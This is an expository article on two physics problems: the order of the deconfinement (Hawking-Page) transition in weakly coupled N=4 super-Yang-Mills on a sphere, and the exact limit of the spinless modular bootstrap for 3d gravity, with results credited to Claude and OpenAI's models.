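Aharony and colleagues had planned to calculate b for two theories, N=4 super-Yang-Mills and pure Yang-Mills, which contains only gluons. In their 2005 paper, they found that b is about −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ² for pure Yang-Mills in three dimensions of space and one of time. The transition is therefore first-order when interactions are weak. Computer simulations of the theory in a large volume, where interactions are strong, also point to a first-order transition for three or more colours. The simplest conclusion is that the transition is abrupt for a sphere of any size.

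The calculation was long. In flat space, each loop in a diagram requires an integral over all possible momenta. On a sphere, the integrals become sums over patterns of vibration, and some of the sums are infinite. The infinities cancel in the final answer, but a theorist has to control them until then without spoiling the theory's symmetry. The standard technique is hard to apply on a sphere, so Aharony and colleagues cut off the sums at a maximum momentum, which breaks the symmetry, and added terms chosen to restore it once they removed the cutoff.

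A value of −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ² gives a very slight ridge. If λ is 0.1, the transition occurs about four parts in ten million below the Hagedorn temperature. The probability that a random fluctuation carries the system over the ridge is roughly e^(−N²|b|/64), which is close to one unless there are more than about 3,000 colours. The transition is abrupt in the limit of infinitely many colours, but with a hundred colours and weak interactions, it would be hard to distinguish from a smooth change.

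A year later, Papadodimas, Shieh and Van Raamsdonk repeated the calculation with one fewer dimension of space (*A second order deconfinement transition for large N 2+1 dimensional Yang-Mills theory*, 2006). The theory again contains only gluons, now on the surface of an ordinary sphere. The same diagrams contribute, and the coefficient they give is positive, at 0.00503. In this theory, deconfinement begins continuously at the Hagedorn temperature, and the third-order transition follows at a slightly higher temperature.

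The two results show that nobody could have safely guessed the sign for N=4 super-Yang-Mills. Removing one dimension was enough to reverse the sign, and the extra fields of the N=4 theory add their own diagrams. The shape of space can matter too. *Phases of a two dimensional large N gauge theory on a torus* (2011) studies gluons in a space whose directions close up on themselves, as on the surface of a doughnut. It finds two continuous transitions when every direction is short, but a single first-order transition when one is long.

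A physicist also could not safely infer the answer at small λ from the black hole result at large λ. The theory that Papadodimas and colleagues studied appears to be a counterexample. Simulations in large volumes suggest that its transition becomes first-order when there are many colours. If so, the transition is continuous on a small sphere and abrupt on a large one, and it must switch at some radius in between. The transition in N=4 super-Yang-Mills could similarly have switched from continuous to abrupt as λ increased.

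### What physicists knew about N=4 before 2026

Physicists made much more progress on the Hagedorn temperature of N=4 super-Yang-Mills than on b. *From Hagedorn to Lee-Yang* (2020), a study of the theory with a finite number of colours, cites an earlier calculation of the partition function to first order in λ. That calculation is enough to find how weak interactions shift the Hagedorn temperature, but calculating b requires the next order.

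Theorists later computed the Hagedorn temperature numerically far beyond weak coupling, as *Hagedorn temperature from holography* (Bigazzi, Canneti and colleagues, 2026) describes. They used the quantum spectral curve, a set of equations that exploits the theory's exceptional symmetry. At large λ, the result agrees with string theory in the first four terms of the series. This is one of the more impressive tests of holographic duality, because no symmetry prevents the Hagedorn temperature from changing with λ.

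In *Thermal Giant Graviton Expansion* (October 2026), Budzik and Sharma recovered the free theory's Hagedorn temperature of 0.380/L from a string theory. They did not need λ to be large because they used an unusual kind of string theory that is equivalent to a simplified version of the gauge theory.

None of this work determines b, however accurately it fixes the Hagedorn temperature. The Hagedorn temperature depends on chains with far fewer than N letters, and interactions shift it by changing the energies of those chains. The quartic coefficient b depends on states with about N² letters, where different chains are no longer independent and the exponential growth breaks down.

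Finding the curvature required calculating the three-loop diagrams for the full theory, with every kind of particle in the loops. Aharony and colleagues had hoped to report the result soon after 2003, but it was still missing when Claude took up the problem and found that b is negative.

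## Claude's calculation and what it shows

For N=4 super-Yang-Mills, Claude found that b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ². Because b is negative, the theory deconfines in a single first-order transition when λ is small, not in two continuous ones. This settles the question left open in 2003.

The coefficient of λ² depends on conventions, which EconoTimes doesn't state when it quotes the number. The figures below use the conventions of Aharony and colleagues, in which λ is g²N, u₁ is tr U/N, and b multiplies N²|u₁|⁴. Some physicists use a coupling half as large, which changes the coefficient to −5.92 × 10⁻³ but keeps it negative.

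The coefficient b looks tiny mainly because it is written in terms of λ, whereas corrections in this theory tend to come in powers of λ/8π², or about λ/79. To first order, for example, interactions raise the Hagedorn temperature by a fraction λ/8π². In this unit, b is −9.2 (λ/8π²)², which is not unusually close to zero. It is also 2.6 times the pure Yang-Mills value of −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ².

### The diagrams

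When λ is zero, the action for the matrix U is easy to find because the letters do not interact. Otherwise the letters can collide, and physicists track the collisions with diagrams in which lines represent particles and the points where they meet represent interactions.

N=4 super-Yang-Mills has seven kinds of interaction. Four join three particles: three gluons, a gluon and two scalars (the theory's six simpler fields), a gluon and two matter particles, or a scalar and two matter particles. The other three join four particles: four gluons, two gluons and two scalars, or four scalars. Pure Yang-Mills has only the two all-gluon interactions.

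A three-particle interaction contributes a factor of g and a four-particle interaction a factor of g². Since b is proportional to λ², it needs every diagram with a total factor of g⁴. Symmetry removes the diagrams that would fall apart if a single line were cut. That leaves six shapes:

| Interactions in the diagram | Shapes |
|---|---|
| Four three-particle | A tetrahedron; a square with two opposite sides doubled |
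| Two three-particle, one four-particle | A triangle with two sides doubled; a triangle with one side doubled and a loop at the opposite corner |
| Two four-particle | Two points with four lines between them; a chain of three loops |

The six shapes are harder to manage because the N=4 theory has more than one kind of particle. In pure Yang-Mills every line of the tetrahedron is a gluon, but in the N=4 theory there are eight ways to assign gluons, scalars and matter particles to its six lines, even if all the scalars count as one kind and all the matter particles as another. The shape with four lines between two points has three versions instead of one. Theorists also have to fix a redundancy in how they describe gluons, which usually adds lines that don't correspond to real particles.

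### Which diagrams give |u₁|⁴

A particle going from one point of a diagram to another can go directly or first go round the circle of time any number of times. Each trip multiplies its colour by U, its anticolour by the inverse of U, and the contribution by e^(−E/T), the usual weight of a letter with energy E. So a line that wraps around the circle represents a letter in the hot gas, while a line that does not wrap represents a particle that exists only during a collision.

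A line that wraps once around the circle has a U on one edge and its inverse on the other. The term |u₁|⁴ needs two of each, so at least two lines must wrap. Cutting two lines of a three-loop diagram leaves one loop, so the number a, the direct part of b, describes two letters from the gas colliding through one loop of short-lived particles.

The indirect part comes from j, which links u₁² to u₂. Two lines have to wrap here too, but the diagrams have only two loops, so no loop is left over. These are the simplest possible collisions, and j is much easier to calculate.

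The weights also show that the pure Yang-Mills calculation could reveal little about the N=4 theory. At the Hagedorn temperature, scalars make up 58 per cent of the letter sum z, matter particles 38 per cent and gluons only 4 per cent. Most of the collisions that determine b in the N=4 theory therefore involve particles that pure Yang-Mills does not contain.

### Sums and infinities

On a sphere, each line of a diagram represents a sum over patterns of vibration. Conservation of angular momentum allows only certain patterns to meet at a point, and the strength of each allowed meeting depends on how much the patterns overlap. The tetrahedron has six lines, so its value is a sum over six sets of patterns, with an overlap to calculate at each of its four corners. Elia reports that the calculation has thousands of terms across all the diagrams.

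The sums over wrapped lines are easy to handle because their weights fall quickly. At the Hagedorn temperature, letters with energy up to 3/L make up 98.5 per cent of z. The remaining loop has no such weight to limit the energy of its particles, and in many of the diagrams the sum over them is infinite.

If a theorist cuts off these sums at a maximum energy, as in the earlier work on gluons, the parts that grow with the cutoff must cancel in the total. The only way to remove a part that did not cancel would be to absorb it into one of the theory's constants, but there is no |u₁|⁴ term of lower order in λ for such a constant to multiply.

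A cutoff breaks the theory's symmetry, and some of that effect remains however high the cutoff goes. The finite part of the result can therefore be wrong even when the infinities cancel. The error is proportional to λ², as b is, so it could reverse the sign of b unless extra terms restore the symmetry.

In the N=4 theory, the calculation must also preserve a second symmetry, supersymmetry, which relates the contributions of gluons, scalars and matter particles. Their patterns have different energies on a sphere, so applying a single maximum energy affects them differently. The usual alternative in flat space is to calculate in slightly fewer than four spacetime dimensions. This preserves the gauge symmetry, but it changes the number of directions in which a gluon can vibrate without changing the matter particles to match, so theorists have to modify the method for supersymmetric theories.

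Once a and j are known, b is given by b = λ²(a − j²/k), which accounts for the adjustment of u₂. In principle u₃ and the rest adjust too, but u₃ first couples to u₁³ in three-loop diagrams, at order λ². Its effect on the action is therefore of order λ⁴ and does not change b at order λ². Claude's result means that a is smaller than j²/k by 1.48 × 10⁻³.

Reed leaves open why the calculation was so complex that nobody finished it. The steps above probably explain most of the difficulty. A method existed, since Aharony and colleagues had already done a calculation of this type for gluons. But the N=4 theory has many more diagrams and two symmetries that the cutoff can disturb, and one mistake among thousands of terms could change the sign of the answer.

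### The checks

According to EconoTimes, the preprint reports that a physicist checked several known cases and that another Claude calculation reached the same result by a different method. Reed says Claude also compared its mathematics with known results and worked out almost every part of the calculation on its own.

A known case is a problem whose answer physicists already have, so the same procedure should reproduce it. EconoTimes does not list the cases the physicist used, but each stage of the work has suitable ones. With λ set to zero, the procedure should give a Hagedorn temperature of 0.380/L, which tests the list of letters. Reproducing the λ/8π² shift in that temperature tests the two-loop diagrams. With the scalars and matter particles removed, the three-loop diagrams should give the −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ² of pure Yang-Mills, which tests the gluon diagrams and the handling of the cutoff.

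Known cases are least useful for checking the new part of the calculation, the three-loop diagrams with scalars and matter particles in the full theory. The second calculation is more valuable there. If a dropped diagram or a badly repaired cutoff had spoiled one calculation, the other, which uses a different method, would be unlikely to produce the same wrong number. Because Claude did both, their agreement is weaker evidence against a mistake they could share, such as a wrong factor in one of the seven interactions. Known cases can catch some of these mistakes.

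The conclusion is also less sensitive to error than the value of b is. If b were wrong by ten per cent, the transition would still be abrupt and its temperature would hardly change. The transition could be continuous only if the error were as large as b itself.

### A worked example

If λ is 0.1, the coefficient b in the action N²(m|u₁|² + b|u₁|⁴) is −1.48 × 10⁻⁵. As the temperature rises, m falls, and when it reaches |b|/2, or 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, a second valley begins to form at |u₁| = 1/2.

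The valleys are equally deep, and the system jumps, when m is |b|/4, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. At |u₁| = 1/2, the first term in the brackets is then 9.25 × 10⁻⁷ and the second is −9.25 × 10⁻⁷, so the action is zero, as it is at u₁ = 0.

Dividing m by K, which is about 10.4L, converts it into a temperature. The transition comes 3.6 × 10⁻⁷/L below the Hagedorn temperature of about 0.380/L, a difference of nine parts in ten million. For water boiling at 100 °C, the same fraction of the absolute temperature would be about 0.00035 °C. At other small values of λ, the difference is 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ λ² of the Hagedorn temperature.

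Interactions also raise the Hagedorn temperature, by 0.13 per cent when λ is 0.1, which is more than a thousand times the gap between the two temperatures. This shift does not affect the argument, because m is zero at the actual Hagedorn temperature. But a theorist who calculated the two temperatures separately to find the gap would need at least seven digits of each.

The size of the jump is almost the same as in the free theory, with a correction proportional to λ.

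As in pure Yang-Mills, the ridge between the valleys is very low. Its height in the action is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ N² when λ is 0.1, so it matters only if there are more than about 2,000 colours. That threshold is about 208/λ, so it rises as the interactions weaken. "Abrupt at weak coupling" therefore means that the number of colours goes to infinity first, and λ becomes small only afterwards. With a fixed number of colours, the ridge stops mattering as λ approaches zero.

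### How far the result reaches

The Hawking-Page transition is now known to be abrupt both when λ is very large and when it is small. In other respects the two ends are far from identical:

| | Small λ | Infinite λ |
|---|---|---|
| Heat absorbed at the transition | 3N²/8L | 3N²/2L |
| Height of the ridge in the action | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ λ²N² | 0.098N² |
| Furthest the hot phase can supercool | 0.0094 λ² per cent | 5.7 per cent |

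The height of the ridge differs far more than the heat does. Even if the small-λ formula held at λ = 1, the ridge there would be about 4,000 times lower than in Hawking and Page's calculation. A black hole in smooth spacetime can supercool noticeably, but its weakly interacting counterpart hardly can.

Elia writes that the result strengthens the link between the gravitational and quantum descriptions at these two extremes. It does so only modestly, because holographic duality did not predict the sign of b. A positive value would have required the new stable black holes that Aharony and colleagues suggested, but it would not have refuted the duality.

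The result also applies only to the theory on a three-dimensional sphere, with temperature as the only variable. On the gravity side, this corresponds to black holes that neither rotate nor carry charge. Rotation or charge would change the weights of the letters and therefore the value of b, so the sign would need a new calculation. The earlier results for gluons show that the sign does not carry over to other gauge theories either.

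The behaviour at intermediate λ is still unknown. Claude's formula is the first term of a series, and the next term, proportional to λ³, could have either sign. If the transition became continuous at some λ, it would have to become abrupt again before λ reached the range where the gravity calculation holds.

The two calculations can be roughly compared at λ = 10, although neither is reliable there. The gravity formula, with its first correction for the length of strings, gives a transition temperature of 0.387/L. In the gauge theory, the first-order shift gives a Hagedorn temperature of 0.428/L, and Claude's value of b puts the transition one per cent lower, at 0.424/L. The two estimates of the transition temperature differ by about 9 per cent, whereas the transition temperatures at zero and infinite λ differ by about a quarter. The estimates are close enough to suggest that a single line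 of transitions could join them, but temperatures alone cannot show whether every transition along that line is abrupt.

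## The modular bootstrap: ruling out theories of gravity by consistency

Claude's first result is about one gauge theory and its gravitational dual, but the modular bootstrap applies to every theory of gravity in three-dimensional AdS, whatever matter it contains. A physicist proposes a list of the energies that objects in such a universe can have, then rules out the theory if no two-dimensional CFT could have the same list.

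### Black holes in three dimensions

With two dimensions of space and one of time, matter does not change the curvature of the empty space around it. A particle at rest only removes a wedge from that space, as if someone had cut a slice out of a paper disc and glued the edges together to make a cone. The function f, whose square root sets the rate of clocks at a distance x from the centre, is

f(x) = x²/L² + 1 − 8GE

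where E is the energy of the object. In five dimensions the last term was −m/x², which fades with distance, but here it is the same everywhere.

If 8GE is less than 1, f never reaches zero and there is no horizon. The angle around the tip of the cone is 360° × √(1 − 8GE), so it shrinks as the particle gets heavier and falls to zero at E = 1/8G. Heavier objects have a horizon at r = L√(8GE − 1). Physicists call them BTZ black holes, after Máximo Bañados, Claudio Teitelboim and Jorge Zanelli, who discovered them in 1992. In five dimensions, general relativity allows black holes of arbitrarily small mass, but a BTZ black hole has an energy of at least 1/8G.

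A BTZ black hole of radius r has temperature r/(2πL²). The temperature always rises with r, so there is no unstable branch of small holes, unlike in five dimensions. The Hawking-Page transition happens at T = 1/(2πL), when the hole has radius L.

### Dimensions and primary states

The dual CFT occupies a circle of radius L. Its central charge, c, measures how many degrees of freedom it has. A single massless field that does not interact has c = 1, and ten of them together have c = 10. In 1986 J. David Brown and Marc Henneaux found that gravity in AdS has c = 3L/2G, so a large central charge means spacetime curves gently enough for general relativity to be reliable.

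Physicists label the states of a CFT by their scaling dimension, Δ, which on this circle is the energy above the vacuum multiplied by L. The lightest BTZ black hole has Δ = L/8G = c/12, which is called the BTZ threshold.

Every two-dimensional CFT has an infinite set of symmetries, called Virasoro symmetries. They include operations that raise the dimension of a state by whole numbers. Applied to one state, these operations produce a tower of others, called descendants. The state at the bottom of the tower is called a primary state. In *A Universal Inequality for CFT and Quantum Gravity*, Hellerman (2009) explains what the towers mean on the gravity side. A primary state is a massive object at rest. Its descendants are the same object in motion, or accompanied by boundary gravitons, which are ripples at the edge of space that cannot travel inwards. The vacuum is also a primary state, with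 Δ = 0, and its descendants contain only boundary gravitons.

Some CFTs have further symmetries, which group their states into larger towers. Physicists expect the dual of a typical theory of gravity to have only the Virasoro symmetry. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* (2016) gives two reasons for this. The simplest extra symmetries can always be removed from a theory, and more elaborate ones suggest that the theory is exactly solvable.

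The simplest theory of gravity would be "pure" gravity, which has no matter. Its only primary states would be the vacuum and black holes, so it would have none between Δ = 0 and about c/12. Nobody knows whether pure gravity exists as a quantum theory. Edward Witten suggested a partition function for it, but he and Alexander Maloney then calculated one directly from gravity and got a different answer, which did not fit any holographic dual (Afkhami-Jeddi, Hartman and Tajdini, *Fast Conformal Bootstrap and Constraints on 3d Gravity*, 2019). The question matters because all known consistent theories of three-dimensional gravity come from string theory, according to *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli, 2019). If pure gravity exists, quantum gravity does not need strings, at least in three dimensions.

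### Exchanging the two circles

The partition function of the CFT adds up the weights of all its states at temperature T:

Z(t) = Σ e^(−2πt(Δ − c/12)), where t = 1/(2πLT)

The −c/12 appears because the vacuum on a circle has a negative energy, −c/12L.

As in the earlier calculations, temperature corresponds to a circle of time with circumference 1/T. Space is a circle too, with circumference 2πL, so the theory occupies a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The CFT has no length scale of its own, so Z can depend only on t, the ratio of the two circumferences. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes the circle of time from the circle of space, and exchanging them turns t into 1/t. Therefore

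Z(t) = Z(1/t)

This is the simplest case of modular invariance, the symmetry that gives the modular bootstrap its name. On the gravity side, the exchange turns AdS filled with hot gas into a BTZ black hole. The two have equal free energies at t = 1, the Hawking-Page temperature.

The equation relates low-energy states to high-energy states. At ten times the Hawking-Page temperature, t = 0.1, and the equation gives Z(0.1) = Z(10). At t = 10 the system is so cold that almost only the vacuum contributes. For c = 12, its weight there is e^(20π), or about 2 × 10²⁷. In the sum for Z(0.1), the vacuum has a weight of only 1.9. Higher-energy states must supply the rest, so there must be an enormous number of them.

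John Cardy used this argument in 1986 to count the states at high energy. Their entropy is

S = 2π√(c(Δ − c/12)/3)

which is exactly a quarter of the circumference of a BTZ horizon divided by G. So the energy of the vacuum alone fixes the entropy of heavy black holes, whatever matter the theory contains.

Cardy's formula cannot rule out a proposed theory, though. It becomes accurate at high enough energies, but how high is not fixed, so no finite list of energy levels could contradict it, as Hellerman points out. He wanted a test that a finite list could fail, and found one at t = 1, halfway between the cold and hot extremes.

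### Hellerman's contradiction

If t is written as e^s, exchanging the circles changes s to −s. Z is then a symmetric function of s, like a hill with identical slopes on either side. Its slope at s = 0 must be zero, and so must its third derivative and every other odd derivative. With ε = Δ − c/12, the first and third derivatives give

Σ ε e^(−2πε) = 0

Σ ε R(ε) e^(−2πε) = 0, where R(ε) = 4π²ε² − 6πε + 1

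Each sum includes every state. In the first sum, the vacuum contributes a negative amount because its ε is −c/12, while states with Δ above c/12 contribute positive amounts.

Hellerman combined the two equations so that the vacuum drops out. Multiplying the first by R(−c/12), subtracting it from the second and removing constant factors gives

Σ Δ (Δ − c/12)(Δ − c/6 − 3/2π) e^(−2πΔ) = 0

The vacuum term is zero because Δ is zero. Suppose every other state had a dimension greater than c/6 + 3/2π. All three factors would be positive for each of those states, so the sum would be positive, which contradicts the equation. At least one state other than the vacuum must therefore have

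Δ ≤ c/6 + 3/2π ≈ c/6 + 0.477

A theory with c = 6, for example, must have a state with Δ no higher than 1.477. Suppose instead that all its excited states had Δ = 1.7. The vacuum contributes −11.6 to the first sum, and cancelling that would take about 18,000 excited states. In the second sum, the vacuum contributes −235 and the 18,000 states contribute +408, so no number of states satisfies both equations. Moving some of them to higher dimensions would increase the mismatch, because R rises with energy.

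This version of the argument fails at large c. Every two-dimensional CFT has a descendant of the vacuum with Δ = 2, so once the bound exceeds 2 it gives no new information. The bound reaches 2 at c ≈ 9.1, but a smooth spacetime requires a much larger c.

Hellerman therefore rewrote the partition function in terms of primary states. The descendants of a primary state multiply its weight by 1/[(1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)…]², where q = e^(−2πt). Mathematicians know how this product changes when t becomes 1/t, so it can be divided out. What remains is another function that the exchange leaves unchanged, in which each primary state contributes

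√t e^(−2πt(Δ − (c − 1)/12))

The vacuum has fewer descendants than other primary states, so its contribution is the same expression with Δ = 0, multiplied by (1 − q)². The first and third derivatives again lead to a contradiction if all the other primary states are too heavy. The limit is now the largest solution of a cubic equation, and Hellerman proved that it is always below c/6 + 0.474.

The proof assumes that c is greater than 1, that energy levels are discrete, that probabilities are never negative and that there are no symmetries beyond Virasoro's. It does not assume that c is large or that spacetime is smooth. When c is large, the proof implies that every theory of gravity in three-dimensional AdS contains an object with an energy of at most about 1/4G, twice the energy of the lightest BTZ black hole.

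At t = 1, exchanging the circles reverses the sign of the average energy, so states near +c/12L have to balance the vacuum at −c/12L. A BTZ black hole at the Hawking-Page temperature has an energy of exactly +c/12L.

Hellerman did not know whether c/6 was the best possible slope. In every known example of the duality, the number of primary states below his limit becomes infinite as c grows, which suggested that the true limit was lower. But those examples have special features, such as supersymmetry, and a typical theory might have a larger gap.

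### More derivatives

Hellerman used two odd derivatives, but there are infinitely many, and each gives an independent equation. A physicist can multiply each equation by any number and add the results. Each primary state then contributes some function f(Δ), and these contributions must sum to zero. If f is positive for the vacuum and never negative above some dimension Δ*, a theory whose other primary states all lie above Δ* is impossible. The aim is to choose numbers that make Δ* as low as possible.

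Adding more derivatives can only improve the bound or leave it unchanged. At the best bound for a given set of derivatives, f is zero for the vacuum and touches zero at a series of other dimensions. A theory exactly at that bound could have states only at those dimensions, because a state anywhere else above Δ* would make the total positive. The calculation therefore also gives a candidate spectrum for such a theory.

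At c = 12, Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues found an upper bound within 10⁻³⁰ of 2, and a candidate spectrum with dimensions 2, 3, 4 and so on. They calculated the number of primary states at Δ = 2 as 196,882, with an error of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. The calculation does not require the dimensions or the numbers of states to be whole numbers. The resulting partition function is that of a known CFT whose symmetries form the Monster, the largest of the exceptional finite groups called sporadic groups.

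### Temperature alone, or spin as well

The method described so far uses only the energies of states, and physicists call it the spinless modular bootstrap. States also have a spin, which measures their momentum around the circle of space. To include spin, physicists rotate this circle by some angle before joining the two ends of time, which produces a twisted torus. A full turn must leave the partition function unchanged, so every spin must be a whole number. Combining full turns with the exchange of the two circles gives infinitely many further conditions.

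The spinless version drops the conditions on spin and keeps only Z(t) = Z(1/t). Its bounds apply to every theory, but they may be weaker than necessary because they do not exclude spectra that violate those conditions.

No spinless calculation of this kind can push the bound below (c − 1)/12. The reason is easiest to see at large c. Adding the vacuum's contribution at t to its value at 1/t gives a total that is unchanged when the circles are exchanged. The added part can be written as a continuous spread of primary states with positive weights, starting at (c − 1)/12. The resulting spectrum satisfies the spinless equations even though it is not that of a real CFT with discrete levels. Hartman and colleagues note that a method that required discrete levels might give a lower bound.

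Including spin can reveal problems that the spinless version misses. *Lightcone Modular Bootstrap and Pure Gravity* (Benjamin, Ooguri and colleagues, 2019) studied states with very large spin and their twist, which is the dimension minus the size of the spin. In pure gravity, every primary state except the vacuum would have a twist of at least (c − 1)/12. The paper's analysis suggests that any CFT with c greater than 1 must have primary states with twist no higher than about (c − 1)/16, which would rule out pure gravity. The paper also confirmed that the partition function Maloney and Witten had calculated, later developed with Christoph Keller, contains a negative density of states, which makes no physical sense.

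This argument does not replace a bound on Δ, which limits how heavy the lightest object can be. A state with low twist and large spin still has a large energy, so a theory could satisfy the twist bound and have no light objects.

### The link to sphere packing

In 2019 Hartman and colleagues found that mathematicians already knew a version of this problem. The sphere-packing problem is to find how much of a space identical spheres can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions the best arrangement is the one grocers use for oranges, but mathematicians also study the problem in any number of dimensions, d.

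The link is exact for CFTs with a larger symmetry, U(1)^c, which adds c conserved currents travelling each way around the circle. Each primary state then has many more descendants. Dividing out their contribution reduces the partition function to a sum of e^(−2πtΔ) over primary states, and exchanging the circles multiplies this sum by t^c.

Now place a sphere at every point of a lattice, a regularly repeating grid, and let r be the distance from one chosen point to another. For suitable lattices, the sum of e^(−πtr²) over all points is multiplied by t^(d/2) when t becomes 1/t. The two sums obey the same equation if

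Δ = r²/2 and d = 2c

The dimension of the lightest primary state corresponds to half the square of the shortest distance between points. That distance limits the size of the spheres, so an upper bound on either the dimension or the sphere size gives an upper bound on the other. Many of the densest packings are not lattices, and the argument needs a second function for those. Nobody has proved that a suitable function always exists, but one existed in every case that Hartman and colleagues tried.

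Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had introduced the same method for sphere packing in 2003. They noticed that its bound nearly matched the density of the best known packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, each of which has an exceptionally symmetric lattice. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the function needed to prove that the lattice in 8 dimensions is optimal, and she and others soon extended the proof to 24 dimensions.

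These cases correspond to c = 4 and c = 12. The shortest distances in the two lattices are √2 and 2, so the largest possible gaps are Δ = 1 and Δ = 2. The packing density formula provides a check in 8 dimensions, where a ball of radius one has volume π⁴/24 and the bound on the density is that volume times (Δ/2)⁴. Setting Δ = 1 gives 0.254, the density of the optimal packing.

Dalimil Mazáč had independently constructed the same functions in 2016 for a different bootstrap problem, about correlations between four points on a line. Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli adapted them to the modular bootstrap and recovered the functions that solve the packing problem in 8 and 24 dimensions. They also applied them to theories with only Virasoro symmetry. At c = 4 and c = 12 the exact bounds are again 1 and 2, which explains the whole numbers in the earlier calculation. For larger c, they used the functions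 to prove a bound of (c + 4)/8, and a refinement lowers the slope to 1/8.503 for very large c. This was the first improvement on Hellerman's slope that did not rely on numerical calculation.

### The best slopes before 2026

With only Virasoro symmetry, earlier numerical calculations had given stronger bounds, but only up to c ≈ 150, where the bound was about c/8.2 and still changing. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues reached much larger c by using the places where f touches zero. With P derivatives, they keep only P/2 primary states besides the vacuum, and the P equations then determine the dimension and number of states at each of those P/2 levels. To solve the equations, they stretch the solution for a smaller P to get a good first guess, then improve it repeatedly.

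They used up to 2,310 derivatives, compared with 92 in earlier work. A calculation took several hours on a laptop, and they estimated that the standard method would need at least ten million processor hours. At c = 1,800 they obtained a strict bound of c/8.956. To estimate the slope for infinite c, they fitted several formulas to results between c = 300 and c = 700. The best was

Δ ≤ c/9.08 + 0.439 ln c − 0.896

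which predicted the value at c = 1,800 to about two parts in 100,000. The other formulas gave slopes of c/9.01 and c/9.04, so the estimate depends only slightly on the choice of formula.

A bound of c/9.08 is well above the BTZ threshold of c/12, so if the extrapolation is right, the spinless bootstrap cannot rule out pure gravity even with unlimited computing power. It can rule out theories whose lightest object is more than about a third heavier than the lightest black hole. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues suggested that including spin might bring the bound down to the threshold. Their method did not extend to that case because the pattern of zeros changes unpredictably as derivatives are added, so they had no reliable way to generate the initial guess.

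A year later, *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* (Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and colleagues, 2020) applied the same technique to theories with U(1)^c symmetry. In sphere-packing terms, the bound on the density in d dimensions falls roughly as 2^(−λd). The best proven value of λ, 0.5991, was published by Grigory Kabatyanskii and Vladimir Levenshtein in 1978. In 4,096 dimensions, the computed exponent was 0.0061 better. This advantage was 0.0007 smaller than in 2,048 dimensions, and each time d doubled, the drop was slightly more than half the previous one. If that pattern continues, the advantage will settle at about 0.0054, which makes λ about 0.6044.

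The corresponding bound on the gap is c/9.869. Since π² is 9.8696, they conjectured that the exact slope is c/π². The sharpest test is in terms of distance, where the data put the relevant constant between 0.318287 and 0.318333, and 1/π is 0.318310. They had no proof or even a rough theoretical argument for this value, and wrote that they had "no great faith in this conjecture". Even a proof that λ exceeds 0.5991 would have been the first improvement to the exponent in more than 40 years.

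The values c/π² and c/9.08 apply to different problems, so the smaller c/π² is not an improvement on c/9.08. With U(1)^c symmetry, the towers of descendants are larger, so fewer states count as primary and the equations change.

| Spinless bound at large c | Virasoro symmetry only | U(1)^c symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Best proven by 2020 | c/8.503 | c/9.797 |
| Extrapolated from computer results | c/9.08 | c/9.869 |
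| Lowest value the method could reach | c/12 | c/12.57, if the link to all packings holds |

In both columns, the proven bound is higher than the extrapolated one, and extrapolation cannot establish an exact value. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026) reports that Claude found the exact limit for the simplest version of the technique.

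## The exact limit that Claude found for the simplest modular bootstrap

According to Anthropic's summary, Claude's second result is the exact limit of the simplest version of a technique for testing theories of quantum gravity. The technique is the modular bootstrap, and its simplest version, the spinless one, uses only the energies of states and the rule Z(t) = Z(1/t). The summary does not give the value of the limit or the symmetry of the theories it applies to.

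Two open problems matched that description at the start of 2026. Physicists had conjectured a limit of c/π² for theories with U(1)^c symmetry, and computer results pointed to a limit of about c/9.08 for theories with only Virasoro symmetry. OpenAI solved the U(1)^c problem in August, more than three months before Anthropic's announcement. The Virasoro problem was still open in October, when *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* (2026) called the size of the largest possible gap the "flagship question" of the modular bootstrap.

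Claude's limit is therefore most likely the exact slope of the spinless bound for Virasoro symmetry at large c. The Virasoro case matters most for gravity, because physicists expect the dual of a typical theory of gravity to have no further symmetry.

### What makes a limit exact

Every earlier bound came from a function f(Δ) that rules out theories whose gap above the vacuum is too large. But finding such a function doesn't settle whether another would give a tighter bound.

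Rastelli describes the search for the best function as a linear optimisation problem. Such problems come in pairs, and the partner of this one is to find a list of dimensions, each with a positive weight, that satisfies Z(t) = Z(1/t) and has the largest possible gap above the vacuum. The weights stand for numbers of states, but they need not be whole numbers, and the list need not belong to an actual CFT.

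If a physicist finds such a list with its lightest state at Δ = 10, no function can prove a bound below 10. With such a function, every state on the list would contribute a positive amount or zero and the vacuum would contribute a positive amount, but the equation requires the total to be zero. Functions therefore give upper bounds on the exact limit, and lists give lower bounds. The exact limit is the value at which these bounds meet, so a proof has to deal with both functions and lists.

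At c = 12, physicists already had a function that proves a bound and a list of states that reaches it. The function, which Hartman and colleagues adapted from sphere packing, proves a bound of 2, and the CFT with Monster symmetry has a gap of exactly 2. For large c, the best function and the best list were far apart. The function gave a slope of 1/8.503. The list combined the vacuum with its image under the exchange of circles, and its other states started at about c/12, which is a slope of about 1/12. The extrapolated slope of 1/9.08 lies between these two slopes.

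### The proof for sphere packing

The closest precedent for an exact limit is a result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). OpenAI's AI determined how well the Cohn–Elkies method, which uses linear optimisation to bound sphere packings, can do in high dimensions. Murtagh, in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math*, describes this as breaking a 48-year-old barrier, referring to the 1978 bound of Kabatyanskii and Levenshtein.

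In d dimensions, the function that proves the bound can be turned into a function g with four properties:

- g depends only on the distance from the origin.
- g is zero at the origin.
- g is never negative beyond some distance r.
- The Fourier transform of g, which breaks it up into waves, is −g.

A smaller r gives a better bound. According to *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π* (Salmon, 2026), OpenAI's proof shows that the smallest possible r approaches √d/π as d grows.

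The proof that r cannot be smaller starts with the total of g over all of space. This total equals the Fourier transform of g at the origin, which is zero because g is zero there, so the positive and negative parts of g cancel. The negative part lies entirely within distance r of the origin, so at least half of the mass of g, meaning the total of |g|, lies there too. It remains to prove that a function equal to minus its own Fourier transform cannot have that much mass so close to the origin.

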